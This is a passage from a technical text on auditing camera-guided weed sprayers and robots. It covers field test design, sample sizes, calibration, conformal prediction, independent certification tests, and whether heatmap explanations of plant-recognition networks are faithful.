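The tester picks plots at random and marks the weeds in them before the machine arrives, because anyone who looks for weeds after the pass may overlook the small ones that the cameras also missed. The markers must not trigger the nozzles, and the spray has to leave a visible trace, such as the blue dye used in the trials of John Deere's sprayer. A fluorescent tracer also lets the tester measure the sprayed area, as Anken, Kramer and Kole showed with dock plants on brown paper in *Sprayer Test for Spot-Sprayers*.

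Marking some crop plants as well helps explain false alarms. Sanchez and Zhang marked 30 soybean plants, ten of which had no weeds beside them. If the machine sprays a soybean plant that stands next to a weed, the nozzle may be too wide. If it sprays one that stands alone, the software has probably mistaken it for a weed.

People make counting errors too. *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (Regnier, Avrin and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules of the ROSE Challenge, a French competition for weeding robots. Two people counted the plants independently, and a third stepped in if their totals differed by more than 10%. The organisers also kept photographs from before and after each pass, and treated one plot conventionally for comparison. A comparison plot is useful in any audit because even broadcast spraying misses a few weeds.

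### Three scores for one robot

A detector's score on images can differ greatly from the machine's results in the field. Ruigrok and colleagues' robot had four cameras under a lit cover and 29 nozzles, each of which sprayed a strip about 10 centimetres wide. They tested it on eight plots and scored the same pass in three ways.

| Level | What counts as one case | Potatoes found or sprayed | Sugar beets taken for potatoes or sprayed |
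|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Each marked plant in each photograph | 57% | not measured |
| Application | Each plant, over all photographs of it | 83% | 1% |
| Field | Each plant in the ground | 96% | 3% |

At the image level, a detection counted only if its box overlapped the true box by at least half. The detector missed many potatoes near the upper edge of the photographs, where daylight leaked under the cover. Its precision was 84%, but precision counts a false alarm that kills a beet the same as one that sprays a stone.

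The application-level score follows the robot's spraying rule, under which one detection was enough to open the nozzle. Consecutive photographs overlapped by 62%, so each plant appeared in up to three. If each photograph gave an independent 57% chance of detection, three photographs would find 1 − 0.43³, or 92%, of the potatoes. The actual figure was 83%, partly because some plants appeared in fewer than three photographs. A plant that is hard to recognise in one photograph is probably also hard to recognise in the next. The rule also increases false alarms, because one mistake in three photographs is enough to spray a beet.

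In the field, the spray reached another 13% of the potatoes, probably because they stood close to potatoes that the software had found. The wide spray also explains some of the damage to the crop, since an average of half of the sprayed beets per plot were close to a potato.

The image score greatly understated how well this robot performed, but it could overstate the performance of a machine whose nozzles open late. The field result is also limited, because the plots were in the same field as some of the training images, and the experts recorded which plants the spray hit, not which ones died.

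A developer can estimate the effect of the nozzles without going to the field. In *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture*, Darbyshire, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2023) divided each image into one to four strips, each representing the area under one nozzle. Where a strip touched a detected weed, their software marked part of that strip as sprayed. The weed coverage rate is the share of real weeds that lie entirely within the marked areas, whether or not the model detected them. The researchers report it with the share of the total area sprayed, because wider nozzles tend to raise both. At best, the simulated sprayer covered 93% of the weeds while spraying 30% of the area. They put the hit rate of broadcast spraying at around 98%. They split their images at random, and the simulation assumes perfect timing, so a real machine in a new field would probably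 do worse.

### How many weeds to mark

Suppose the tester marks 300 weeds and the spray reaches all of them. The machine may still have a small miss rate, p, and have been lucky. If the weeds are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a sprayer hits all n weeds in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. A test of 300 weeds without a miss therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% at that confidence level. Sanchez and Zhang's sprayer hit all 30 weeds they had marked, so its miss rate could be as high as about 10%. They ran the test three times, but repeated runs over the same plants don't add new weeds to the sample.

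Weeds in the same plot are not independent, because a sprayer that misses one is more likely to miss its neighbours. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of marked weeds per plot and ρ is the correlation between weeds in a plot. At ρ = 0 the weeds are independent, and at ρ = 1 the sprayer hits either all the weeds in a plot or none of them. Dividing the number of weeds by the design effect gives the effective number, which is the number of independent weeds that would be equally informative. The table shows four ways to distribute 300 weeds with an assumed correlation of 0.3.

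| Plots × weeds per plot | Design effect | Effective number of weeds | Upper limit on miss rate if none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 × 3 | 1.6 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 30 × 10 | 3.7 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 10 × 30 | 9.7 | 31 | 9.7% |

Marking a few weeds in many plots is better than marking many weeds in a few. A test without misses can't show how strongly misses in the same plot are correlated, so the tester has to estimate this from earlier trials. The data on 7,164 weeds from the 2022 trials of Deere's sprayer would allow that.

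To show with 95% confidence that a sprayer reaches at least 95% of weeds, a tester needs 59 independent weeds without a miss. A good machine that misses only 2% of weeds has a 30% chance of passing this test. A test that allows up to four misses in 181 weeds provides the same assurance, and the same machine would pass it about 70% of the time. If the weeds are not independent and the design effect is 3.7, the two tests require about 220 and 670 weeds.

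By this standard, Ruigrok and colleagues' robot did not clearly meet its 95% requirement, although they conclude that it did. Their plots probably contained 200 to 300 potato plants. If the spray missed 4% of them, the true miss rate could still be about 7%, even if the result for each plant were independent of the others.

### Reporting each field and each software version

An audit report should give the result for every field as well as the average. The worst result found depends on how many fields the tester visits. If a system fails on one farm in ten, a tester who visits ten randomly chosen farms has a 35% chance of visiting none where it fails. It takes 29 farms to bring that chance below 5%.

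The report should also record the software version, the sensitivity setting (and the threshold behind that setting, if the manufacturer discloses it), the nozzles and the speed.

After a software update, testers can partly automate the retest if they have kept the images from the original audit. They run the new software on the old images and compare the application-level scores plant by plant. The comparison can detect small changes because the plants and light are the same. It cannot detect a change in valve timing or in the cameras, so testers still need a short field pass with newly marked weeds. They also have to keep the stored images from the manufacturer, since a model trained on them would score well without having improved elsewhere.

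### Confidence scores and calibration

No audit can include every field a machine will work in, so it would help if the machine could signal when its answers may be wrong. The obvious signal is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its answer. Confidence is only useful if the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

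The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into M bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the differences:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose one bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 90% are correct, and the only other bin has 40 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 60% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

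A model's calibration, like its accuracy, can get much worse in a new field. Celikkan and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It was about 0.005 in the field the model was trained on and 0.129, or about 13 percentage points, in a new field. The low ECE in the training field may also make the model look better calibrated on plants than it is, because the ECE covers all pixels and bare soil is easy to recognise.

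The researchers also tested a probabilistic version of the network. It processes each image five times, randomly switching off half of certain internal values each time, and averages the five answers. If the averaged probability is spread over several classes, the network is uncertain. In the new field, this version reduced the ECE to 0.089 and raised the mIoU from 53% to 59%. Most of the improvement was in recognising maize. The extra passes take time, and a fast-moving sprayer has very little time to process each image.

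While it works, a sprayer can monitor its uncertainty but not its ECE, which can't be calculated without the correct answers. Celikkan and colleagues found high uncertainty where dense weeds had led the network to miss maize plants, and they suggest that a machine could withhold spray there. They illustrate this with example images but do not report how many errors such a rule would catch or how often it would leave real weeds unsprayed.

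### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one, and the user chooses how often the set has to contain the right answer. In *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025) applied it to a network that classifies small images as weed, background or one of four crops. Three of the researchers worked for EXXACT Robotics, a French company that develops precision sprayers.

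The developer first chooses a tolerated error rate, α, here 10%, and sets aside some labelled images that the model has not trained on. These are called calibration images. For each one, the software calculates a nonconformity score, which is high if the model found the correct answer unlikely. The simplest version is

score = 1 − probability given to the correct class

Suppose there are 99 calibration images of weeds. The software sorts their scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the limit, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If this limit is 0.80, the set for a new image includes "weed" when the score for weed is no higher than 0.80, which means the model gives weed a probability of at least 0.20. Each crop and the background have their own limits, calculated in the same way. An image with a probability of 0.65 for corn and 0.25 for weed might therefore get the set "corn or weed".

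The machine sprays whenever the set includes "weed". With this simple score, the method amounts to choosing the decision threshold from data, here 0.20. Melki and colleagues used a score that adds a penalty when the model gives other classes a higher probability.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new image could just as well have been one of the calibration images. If this assumption holds, a new weed's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the machine sprays the weed. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, but a poor model will include "weed" in many more sets, so the machine will spray more of the field.

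The separate limit for weeds matters because, with one limit for all classes, the sets could contain the right answer 90% of the time overall and still leave out "weed" for a quarter of the weeds. This could happen if the model recognised crops and soil more reliably.

Melki and colleagues first used calibration and test images from the same farms. The method reached 90% of the weeds, as intended, while the ordinary classifier reached 82%. It sprayed 40% of the images, although only 29% contained weeds. Spraying only when "weed" was the only label in the set reduced the sprayed share to 25% but reached only 70% of the weeds.

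The researchers then applied the same limits to ten new farms. They treated each image as one spray location and did not spray a real field.

| New farm | Weeds sprayed | Images with weeds | Images sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm 0 | 94% | 42% | 60% |
| Farm 4 | 88% | 36% | 43% |
| Farm 5 | 94% | 24% | 69% |
| Farm 7 | 90% | 22% | 46% |
| Farm 8 | 94% | 37% | 57% |
| Farm 10 | 92% | 27% | 39% |
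| Farm 20 | 78% | 17% | 39% |
| Farm 21 | 94% | 12% | 30% |
| Farm 23 | 85% | 27% | 43% |
| Farm 26 | 90% | 46% | 58% |

Melki and colleagues conclude that the method maintains its guarantee on new farms. The average of about 90% fits that conclusion, but three of the ten farms fell short, and on Farm 20 the system missed 22% of the weeds, more than twice the tolerated rate. The guarantee requires new images to be exchangeable with the calibration images, and images from a new farm are not, so the good average was not guaranteed. If a new farm's weeds look less typical, their scores are higher, and more than 10% of them exceed the limit.

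The researchers suggest that larger prediction sets can warn of poor performance, but their figures only partly support this. Prediction sets for weeds contained an average of 1.24 classes across all the new farms. The average was higher on Farms 20 and 23, at 1.35 and 1.39, and the system missed too many weeds on both. But it was also high on Farm 5, at 1.38, where the system reached 94% of the weeds while spraying far too much. On Farm 4, the system missed too many weeds even though the average was 1.24.

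*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that the guarantee also fails if the mix of classes changes, so each new setting needs its own calibration images. A separate limit for weeds solves this problem when a field just has more or fewer weeds, but not when a larger share of them belongs to a species that is hard for the model to identify.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification* (Melki, Diallo and colleagues, 2023) calculated separate limits for 15 combinations of location and sky condition. With a single limit, the sets included the right answer for 87% of the sunny images from one location and 99% of the overcast images from another. Every combination came within two percentage points of 90% when it had its own limit. However, the method needs labelled images from each combination,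 so it cannot provide a limit for a location the developer has never visited.

A farmer could supply calibration images from the new field, but a small number of images gives only a rough limit. With 99 independent weeds, the true share of weeds that the machine sprays would usually lie between about 84% and 95%. The range would be wider if the weeds came from only a few plots.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

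A system can also withhold an answer and leave the decision to someone else. *Maintaining User Trust Through Multistage Uncertainty Aware Inference* (Agrawal, Papanai and White, 2024) describes an early example in farming, an app for Indian cotton farmers that counts bollworms in photographs of pest traps. The tested version recommends no action for zero bollworms, caution for one to seven, and spraying for eight or more.

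A small model on the phone counts the insects twice, once with a low confidence threshold and once with a high one. If both counts lead to the same advice, as with 12 and nine insects, the farmer receives it at once. If they lead to different advice, as with nine and six, the app sends the photograph to a larger model on a server. If that model's result is also uncertain, a human expert decides.

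The researchers found that sending more photographs onwards improved the advice, but they tested this on the same 2,093 images they had used to choose the thresholds. They also assumed that the expert was always right. In practice, delay was a major problem. The phone gave a result in less than a second, while the server took about seven hours on average because many farmers had poor internet connections.

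Deferring uncertain images to a person could work for stand counts, which farmers don't need within seconds. A moving sprayer can't wait for a person, so when the model is uncertain, the sprayer must immediately either spray the plant or return to broadcast application. Deferral also misses confident errors. If a model labels a dandelion as a dock plant with high confidence, nobody will review the image.

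### Independent tests

The ROSE Challenge is the most thorough independent test of weeding robots described here. French ministries launched it with the national research agency, and it ran from 2018 to 2021 with four teams. The metrology laboratory LNE and the agricultural research institute INRAE, both public bodies, organised the tests.

Regnier and colleagues describe separate tests of detection, weeding and the complete process. For the detection test, each robot photographed the same rows and submitted its answers soon afterwards. Experts then labelled a random sample of 250 images. The organisers scored errors with this formula:

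error rate = (misses + false alarms + 2 × confusions) / number of real plants

A confusion is a crop plant labelled as a weed or the reverse. If a robot missed 10 of 100 plants, reported 5 that did not exist and confused another 5, it made 20 errors, so its error rate was 20%.

For the weeding test, the organisers put yellow discs around weeds and blue ones around crop plants, so that they could see how well a robot removed weeds even if it recognised plants poorly. The test of the complete process used no discs. People counted the weeds and crop plants before the robot's pass, just after it and about three days later. Separate tests help a developer find out whether a failure comes from the camera or the tool.

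The robots had fairly favourable conditions. They worked at one site, in maize and beans, with four weed species that the organisers had sown. The challenge therefore provided little evidence about performance in an unfamiliar field. A European successor, ACRE, added a site in Italy and further species. The ROSE organisers announced results at participant meetings after each campaign and planned to publish them after the final campaign.

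Official sprayer tests concentrate on the mechanical parts. The Julius Kühn-Institut, Germany's federal research centre for cultivated plants, offers manufacturers a voluntary approval. Its *Anforderungen an autonom fahrende Applikationssysteme (AAS)* (2026) sets out additional requirements for self-driving sprayers. The machine must report a failed nozzle within one second, and it must stop spraying if the wind stays above five metres per second, if it loses its data connection or if it leaves the defined area. The guideline mentions that such machines often use sensors to detect their targets, but it contains no test of how accurately they recognise weeds.

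The Julius Kühn-Institut says it issues a test report and adds a machine to its list of approved equipment after a positive result. It does not routinely publish failures, so a buyer can't tell whether an unlisted machine failed or never took the test. Approval lasts five years, according to the German yearbook article *Pflanzenschutztechnik* (2018). A sprayer's software may change many times in that period.

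*Test procedures for Spot Sprayers* (2024) reports that the existing standard for inspecting sprayers already in use also does not cover the components that recognise plants, although it suits the rest of the machine well, with a few exceptions. Anken and colleagues describe a test in which the camera reads a QR code, but this checks only whether the nozzles open and close in the right place. They list how to test the camera system as an unsolved problem.

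LCAS (2026), a robotics group at the University of Lincoln, reports that the German Agricultural Society (DLG) helped to organise a 2026 robot competition that included precision spraying. The teams entered their own robots, so the event did not test commercial products.

Public research institutes do publish unfavourable results. *Comparing a camera-AI-controlled inter- and intrarow weeding system* (2025), a study from the Swiss institute Agroscope, reports that an AI-controlled weeder removed nearly 90% of the weeds within the crop rows but damaged 25% of the crop. A favourable Agroscope study, *Merkmale eines Spot Sprayers zur Behandlung von Rumex obtusifolius auf Wiesen* (Anken and Latsch, 2023), found that the Ecorobotix ARA, a commercial spot sprayer, correctly recognised more than 90% of the dock plants in three meadows.

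## What explanation methods reveal about a model's errors

A field test can show that a sprayer misses one weed in ten, but not why. Knowing the cause helps testers predict where else the machine will fail. For example, a model that recognises weeds partly by their shadows might work well in sunshine and poorly under cloud. Testers can use explanation methods to look for such causes in the model itself. The most common methods produce a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the output. The map is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. An unfaithful map can still look convincing to an agronomist, so testers have to check the explanation as well as the model.

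### How Grad-CAM works

One of the most widely used methods is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. The last layers of an image network produce a stack of small grids called feature maps, each with high values where the image contains a certain pattern. Grad-CAM first works out how much each map matters to the score of a class such as "weed". It calculates how much the score would change if a value in the map rose slightly (the gradient), and averages this over all positions:

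αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

A tiny network might divide an image into quarters and have three feature maps, for leaf edges, dark areas and crop leaves. If the gradients for the dark-area map are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 in the four quarters, its weight is their average, 0.5. The same calculation might give 0.2 for the leaf-edge map and −0.4 for the crop-leaf map.

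| Quarter of the image | Leaf edges (weight 0.2) | Dark areas (weight 0.5) | Crop leaves (weight −0.4) | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The heatmap is strongest in the bottom right quarter, which contains a dark area and no leaf edges. A real network's feature maps have no such labels, and the user sees only the last column, as a colour overlay on the photograph. The user learns that this area raised the weed score but has to guess that darkness was the reason.

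Grad-CAM's grid is also coarse. *FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to a network whose last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel image. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, which is 3.2 centimetres of ground at one millimetre per pixel, so a two-centimetre seedling and the shadow beside it could fall into the same cell.

SmoothGrad gives a finer map than Grad-CAM. It calculates how strongly each pixel affects the score and averages the results over several noisy copies of the image. Occlusion mapping covers one small patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. It needs only the model's outputs, while Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad also need access to the model's internal values.

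### Explanations from training images and concepts

Example-based methods look for the training images that led the model to its answer. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use one that compares two gradients. The first describes how the model's adjustable values affect its error on a training image, and the second does the same for a test image. The method measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

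similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

In a model with only two adjustable values, if two images have gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), the gradients' similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so further training on the first image would also reduce the error on the second. If the second gradient were (−4, −3), the similarity would be −0.96, and training on the first image would increase the error on the second.

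When a network classified a sheep as a dog, the method identified the two training images that contributed most to the mistake. One showed a dalmatian that resembled the sheep, and the other showed a dog and a sheep together. Bacha and George then calculated a heatmap over each training image to find the part responsible. In the second image, that part was the dog.

They also tested whether these heatmaps pick out the right pixels. For 1,000 pairs of training and test images, they kept the 20% of pixels in the training image that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with an average colour and trained the network for one more step. The error measure for the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead.

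Concept-based methods start from an idea that people can name, such as shadows. In one called TCAV, the user collects images of the concept, and the software finds the corresponding direction in the network's internal values. It then measures how the weed score changes along that direction. This could show whether darkness itself raises the score, which a heatmap does not show, but only if someone thought of testing for shadows.

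### Shadows in sugarcane

*Weed Detection in Challenging Field Conditions* (Saleh, Hatano and Rahimi Azghadi, 2025), an Australian study, used Grad-CAM to look for the causes of errors in a weed classifier. The researchers cut about 975 labelled photographs of sugarcane infested with Guinea grass into quarters and trained a network to predict whether each quarter contained the weed. Its F1 score was 0.89, but the heatmaps often highlighted strong shadows or background texture instead of the weed's leaves. The researchers call this "shadow bias".

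In response, they replaced the classifier with detectors trained on whole photographs. They then used a detector to label about 10,000 new photographs automatically and trained a second detector on these pseudo-labels together with the original labels. The table shows the results for YOLOv12-s, the better of the two detector types.

| | Original labels only | With pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| mAP@50 | 80.7 | 82.8 |
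| mAP over stricter overlaps (50% to 95%) | 54.3 | 52.9 |
| Precision | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Recall | 77.1% | 78.2% |

The paper's discussion reports a gain in recall of about three percentage points, but its tables show 1.1. With only about 100 test photographs, a difference that small could be due to chance. The detectors labelled both sugarcane and Guinea grass, and the paper doesn't report recall for Guinea grass separately.

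Saleh and colleagues say their framework helps reduce the shadow bias, but they did not test this. They show no heatmaps for the detectors and do not compare scores on shadowed and unshadowed photographs. Having to place a box around the plant may discourage a detector from relying on shadows, but a weed's shadow usually lies right next to the weed and could still help the detector find it. The pseudo-labels could also pass the bias on to the second detector, because any shadow the first one confidently labels as a weed becomes a training example.

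The researchers had sorted their labelled photographs into a clear, well-lit group and a darker group with strong shadows. They could have scored each group separately, before and after the changes, to see whether any gap between them had narrowed. It is not certain that there was a gap, because a classifier trained and tested on the clear group alone had an F1 score of 0.88, the same as one trained and tested on both groups.

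### Classifying plants from patches of background

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses the background is to remove the plant. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, using eight public datasets of weeds, crops, plant diseases and flowers. They trained four standard networks on whole images, then tested them, without retraining, on enlarged 20 × 20 pixel patches from the four corners and centre of each test image. The patches mostly showed soil, surrounding vegetation or other background. A network that relied only on the plant should do no better on them than random guessing.

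Patch accuracy was above chance for six of the eight datasets and at least ten percentage points above chance for four, three of which contain weeds. The table shows averages over the four networks and, for patches, over the five positions.

| Dataset | Classes | Chance | Whole images | Patches | Patches, with equal numbers per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% | Two networks at chance, two above |
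| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | Close to chance |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% | All four networks above chance |

Class imbalance explains much of the seemingly alarming WeedCrop and DeepWeeds results, because a network can score well by always giving the most common label. Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal numbers of images from each class. In DeepWeeds, the network's apparent ability to classify background almost disappeared.

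In WeedCrop, two of the networks now had an accuracy of about 50%, with precision averaging 25% and F1 averaging 33% across the two classes. A network that gives every patch the same label gets these scores. Its precision is 50% for that class and zero for the other, and its F1 is 67% for that class and zero for the other.

This also casts doubt on the networks' accuracy on whole WeedCrop images. If those two networks gave every patch the more common label, their accuracy in the original test was that label's share of the images. No network exceeded 92.4% on the patches, so the share is probably a little over 90%. Always choosing the more common label would then score about as well as the networks did on whole images, so their 92.2% accuracy is weak evidence that they can tell weeds from crops.

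The other two WeedCrop networks stayed above chance, but the balanced test set was small. It contained about 40 images per class if the rarer class makes up about 8% of the images.

OpenSprayer provides the strongest evidence of background use, because all four networks could still classify its patches well above chance after balancing. The test does not identify the cause, which could be soil colour, vegetation density, light or some quirk of image collection. Some patches, especially those from the centre, may also contain part of a weed.

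Even for OpenSprayer, the test shows only that the networks can get some information from the background. They may rely on it much less when the whole plant is visible. Nor does a low score prove that networks ignore the background. For PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs taken under controlled conditions, patch accuracy was 12.9%, compared with 6.7% by chance. Yet *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) reports that an earlier model trained on just eight background pixels from each PlantVillage image reached 49%, where chance was 2.6%. The background contained plenty of information about the disease label, but the networks in the patch test either had not learned it or could not extract it from a small, enlarged corner.

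### What hidden neurons respond to

In the same paper, published in November 2026, Dalal and colleagues studied what the hidden neurons of the four networks respond to in such patches. They treated each feature map, averaged to a single number per patch, as one neuron. They then used concept induction, which searches for a logical description that fits the patches with high values for a neuron but not those with low values.

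The researchers measured 338 properties of each patch, such as the strength of its edges and the coarseness of its texture, and divided each property into ranges. For each neuron, they used patches that produced at least 80% of its highest value as positive examples and patches that produced at most 20% as negative ones. Software then searched for a description that separated the two groups, such as a certain texture measure lying between 0.105 and 0.150. Finally, the researchers tested whether new patches that fitted the description produced clearly higher values.

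The researchers started with 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of properties. Of these, 48,013 reached the final check and 13,164 passed, or 27.4% of those checked and 12.5% of the total. Descriptions based on edges passed most often, at 64.5%, followed by one type of texture measure at 60.9%. But the researchers, who used a language model to decide which families to test in which layers, tested these two only in the middle layers. Descriptions generally did better there, with an average pass rate of 40%, compared with 12% in the deepest layers examined.

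These "concepts" would not help an agronomist much because they are ranges of edge and texture measurements, not things a person could look for in a field, such as shadows, stubble or wet soil. The study also found only associations, because it did not change any of the properties to see whether the classification changed.

The pass rates do not indicate how strongly a network relies on the background. The rate was 22% for OpenSprayer, where the patches were clearly informative, and 28% for a flower dataset, where they were almost useless. The neurons evidently respond to background edges and textures whether or not these help with classification.

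### Two ways a heatmap can mislead

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when testers replace the network's trained values with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018 and found that some methods produce nearly identical maps for trained and untrained networks, as Saini and Manikandan recount. Such maps depend mostly on the image, for example on the outlines of leaves.

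Saini and Manikandan ran the check on a network that identifies crop diseases in PlantVillage images with 99% accuracy. They randomised its layers step by step, starting with the final one, and calculated the rank correlation between the new heatmap and the original. A value of 1 means the pixels rank in the same order in both maps.

| Randomised part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
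| Final classification layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature layer | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next group of layers | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Grad-CAM's map changed considerably as soon as researchers randomised the classification layer. SmoothGrad's map hardly changed until they had randomised several more layers, so it depended less on what the classifier had learned.

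SmoothGrad's maps looked more convincing than Grad-CAM's. The highest point of the map fell on diseased tissue in 62% of the images for SmoothGrad, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. But diseased spots stand out from the rest of the leaf, so a method that mainly traces contrast would highlight them whether or not the model used them. These figures are approximate, because the researchers estimated the diseased areas from leaf colour and ran the randomisation check on only 40 images of apple leaves.

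A heatmap also cannot highlight something that isn't in the image. Bacha and George showed this by training a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of every training image of a sheep. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which would suggest that the network had based its wrong classification on the animal itself. The example-based method instead identified training images of sheep with the red square, and its heatmaps highlighted the square.

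If nearly all the weeds in the training images had a dark shadow beside them, the model might learn to rely on the shadow and miss weeds on overcast days. A heatmap of a missed weed would have no shadow to highlight, so the developer might wrongly conclude that the leaves were the problem.

### Convincing heatmaps and faithful ones

Many studies present a few heatmaps and interpret them without any test. In *Multi-growth stage plant recognition* (2023), Coleman, Kutugata and colleagues trained detectors to find Palmer amaranth in cotton. Some of their heatmaps highlighted cotton leaves, and they inferred that the model partly confused the crop with the weed. But in its most confident errors, the detector rarely mistook cotton for Palmer amaranth. It more often confused small grasses and morningglories with Palmer amaranth seedlings. The model may have used the highlighted cotton leaves to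 recognise the crop correctly. The researchers also took highlighted soil as a sign of background bias, which they could have tested by changing the soil in the images.

A common test of a heatmap's faithfulness removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's probability for its original answer after each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve. A faithful heatmap should give a low score because the probability should fall quickly. The insertion score is calculated by starting with a blurred image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful heatmap should give a high score.

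In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) ran both tests on a network that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. The abstract cites Grad-CAM as evidence that the network relies on diseased parts of the leaf rather than the background. Two versions of Grad-CAM had insertion scores of 0.93, slightly better than the 0.90 for restoring pixels in random order. Their deletion scores were 0.34 and 0.36, clearly worse than the 0.23 for random deletion. The heatmaps passed the randomisation check.

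Mandal and colleagues say the deletion scores were poor because the leaf fills most of the image and the evidence is spread across it. If so, a heatmap with a few bright spots understates how much of the leaf the network uses. Another possible reason is that random deletion, which scatters holes over the entire image, disrupts the network more than one compact hole does. In either case, the tests support a weaker conclusion than the one in the abstract. The researchers also photographed the plants against a uniform background, so the images could not show whether the network would ignore soil and other vegetation in a field.

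The random comparison is essential, because without it a deletion score of 0.36 would have looked respectable. Saini and Manikandan report a deletion score of 0.39 and an insertion score of 0.78 for Grad-CAM on their main model, but they did not calculate a random baseline. They acknowledge the omission and use the scores only to compare methods on the same model.

### Heatmaps as a warning of unreliable predictions

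In an earlier study, *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction*, Kierdorf and Roscher (2023) tried to use heatmaps to flag errors automatically. Cauliflower growers have to judge when each head is ready, although leaves usually hide it. The researchers trained a network to predict from overhead images whether a plant would be ready within three days, and it was right for 72% of the test images.

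The researchers calculated Grad-CAM maps for 196 validation images and used software to group them into eight clusters by similarity. About 95% of the predictions in one cluster were wrong, and it contained more than 70% of all the errors. In most other clusters, fewer than 20% were wrong. The researchers then assigned each test image to the cluster with the most similar maps and reversed the predictions for images assigned to the error-heavy cluster. This raised test accuracy from 72% to 88%.

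That improvement is surprisingly large, because in a two-class problem a network that finds no useful features should still be right about half the time, not 5% of the time. The paper does not specify whether the heatmaps explain the predicted class or the correct one. If they explain the correct class, wrong predictions would tend to produce weak or scattered maps, because Grad-CAM sets negative evidence to zero. The method could not then work on a farm, because it would require knowing the correct class in advance.

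The result also depended on the type of heatmap. With occlusion maps, errors were spread fairly evenly over the clusters, at 10% to 30% in each. Kierdorf and Roscher did not use these maps to correct predictions. All the images came from one field on four dates, so even the Grad-CAM clusters might not separate errors from correct predictions elsewhere.

### Explaining a plant count

Plant counters can be easier to inspect than classifiers. A detector's boxes mark the plants it counted, and a user can add up the values in any part of a density map to see how much that part contributed to the count. The density map shows where the count came from because the model calculates the count from it, whereas software produces a Grad-CAM map only after the model has made its prediction.

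Such a map can reveal errors that cancel out in the total count. In the earlier example, where the model missed 15 crop plants and counted 15 weeds as crop, the values over the weeds would add up to about 15, and those over the missed plants would be close to zero. Someone who knows which plants are weeds would notice both errors.

The map is less informative where plants stand close together. Because the TasselNet models spread each window's count over all its pixels, part of a weed's contribution can appear over the crop plant next to it. The map also doesn't show why the model counted the weed. Finding that out would require applying one of the methods for classifiers to the count instead of a class score.

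### What an auditor can infer

A heatmap can suggest a cause of errors, which the auditor can then test by changing that cause and nothing else. Suppose the heatmaps highlight shadows. The auditor photographs 100 weeds twice, once in direct sun and once under a screen that softens the shadows, and runs the model on both sets. It finds 12 weeds only in the photographs with shadows and 2 only in those without. If shadows made no difference, each of these 14 weeds would be equally likely to fall into either group. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would be

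2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013

or 1.3%. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the system depends on the shadows and that softening them costs it about ten weeds in every hundred. Because a screen also dims the light, the camera's exposure would have to compensate. Photographs of shadows on bare soil would test for the opposite error, false alarms.

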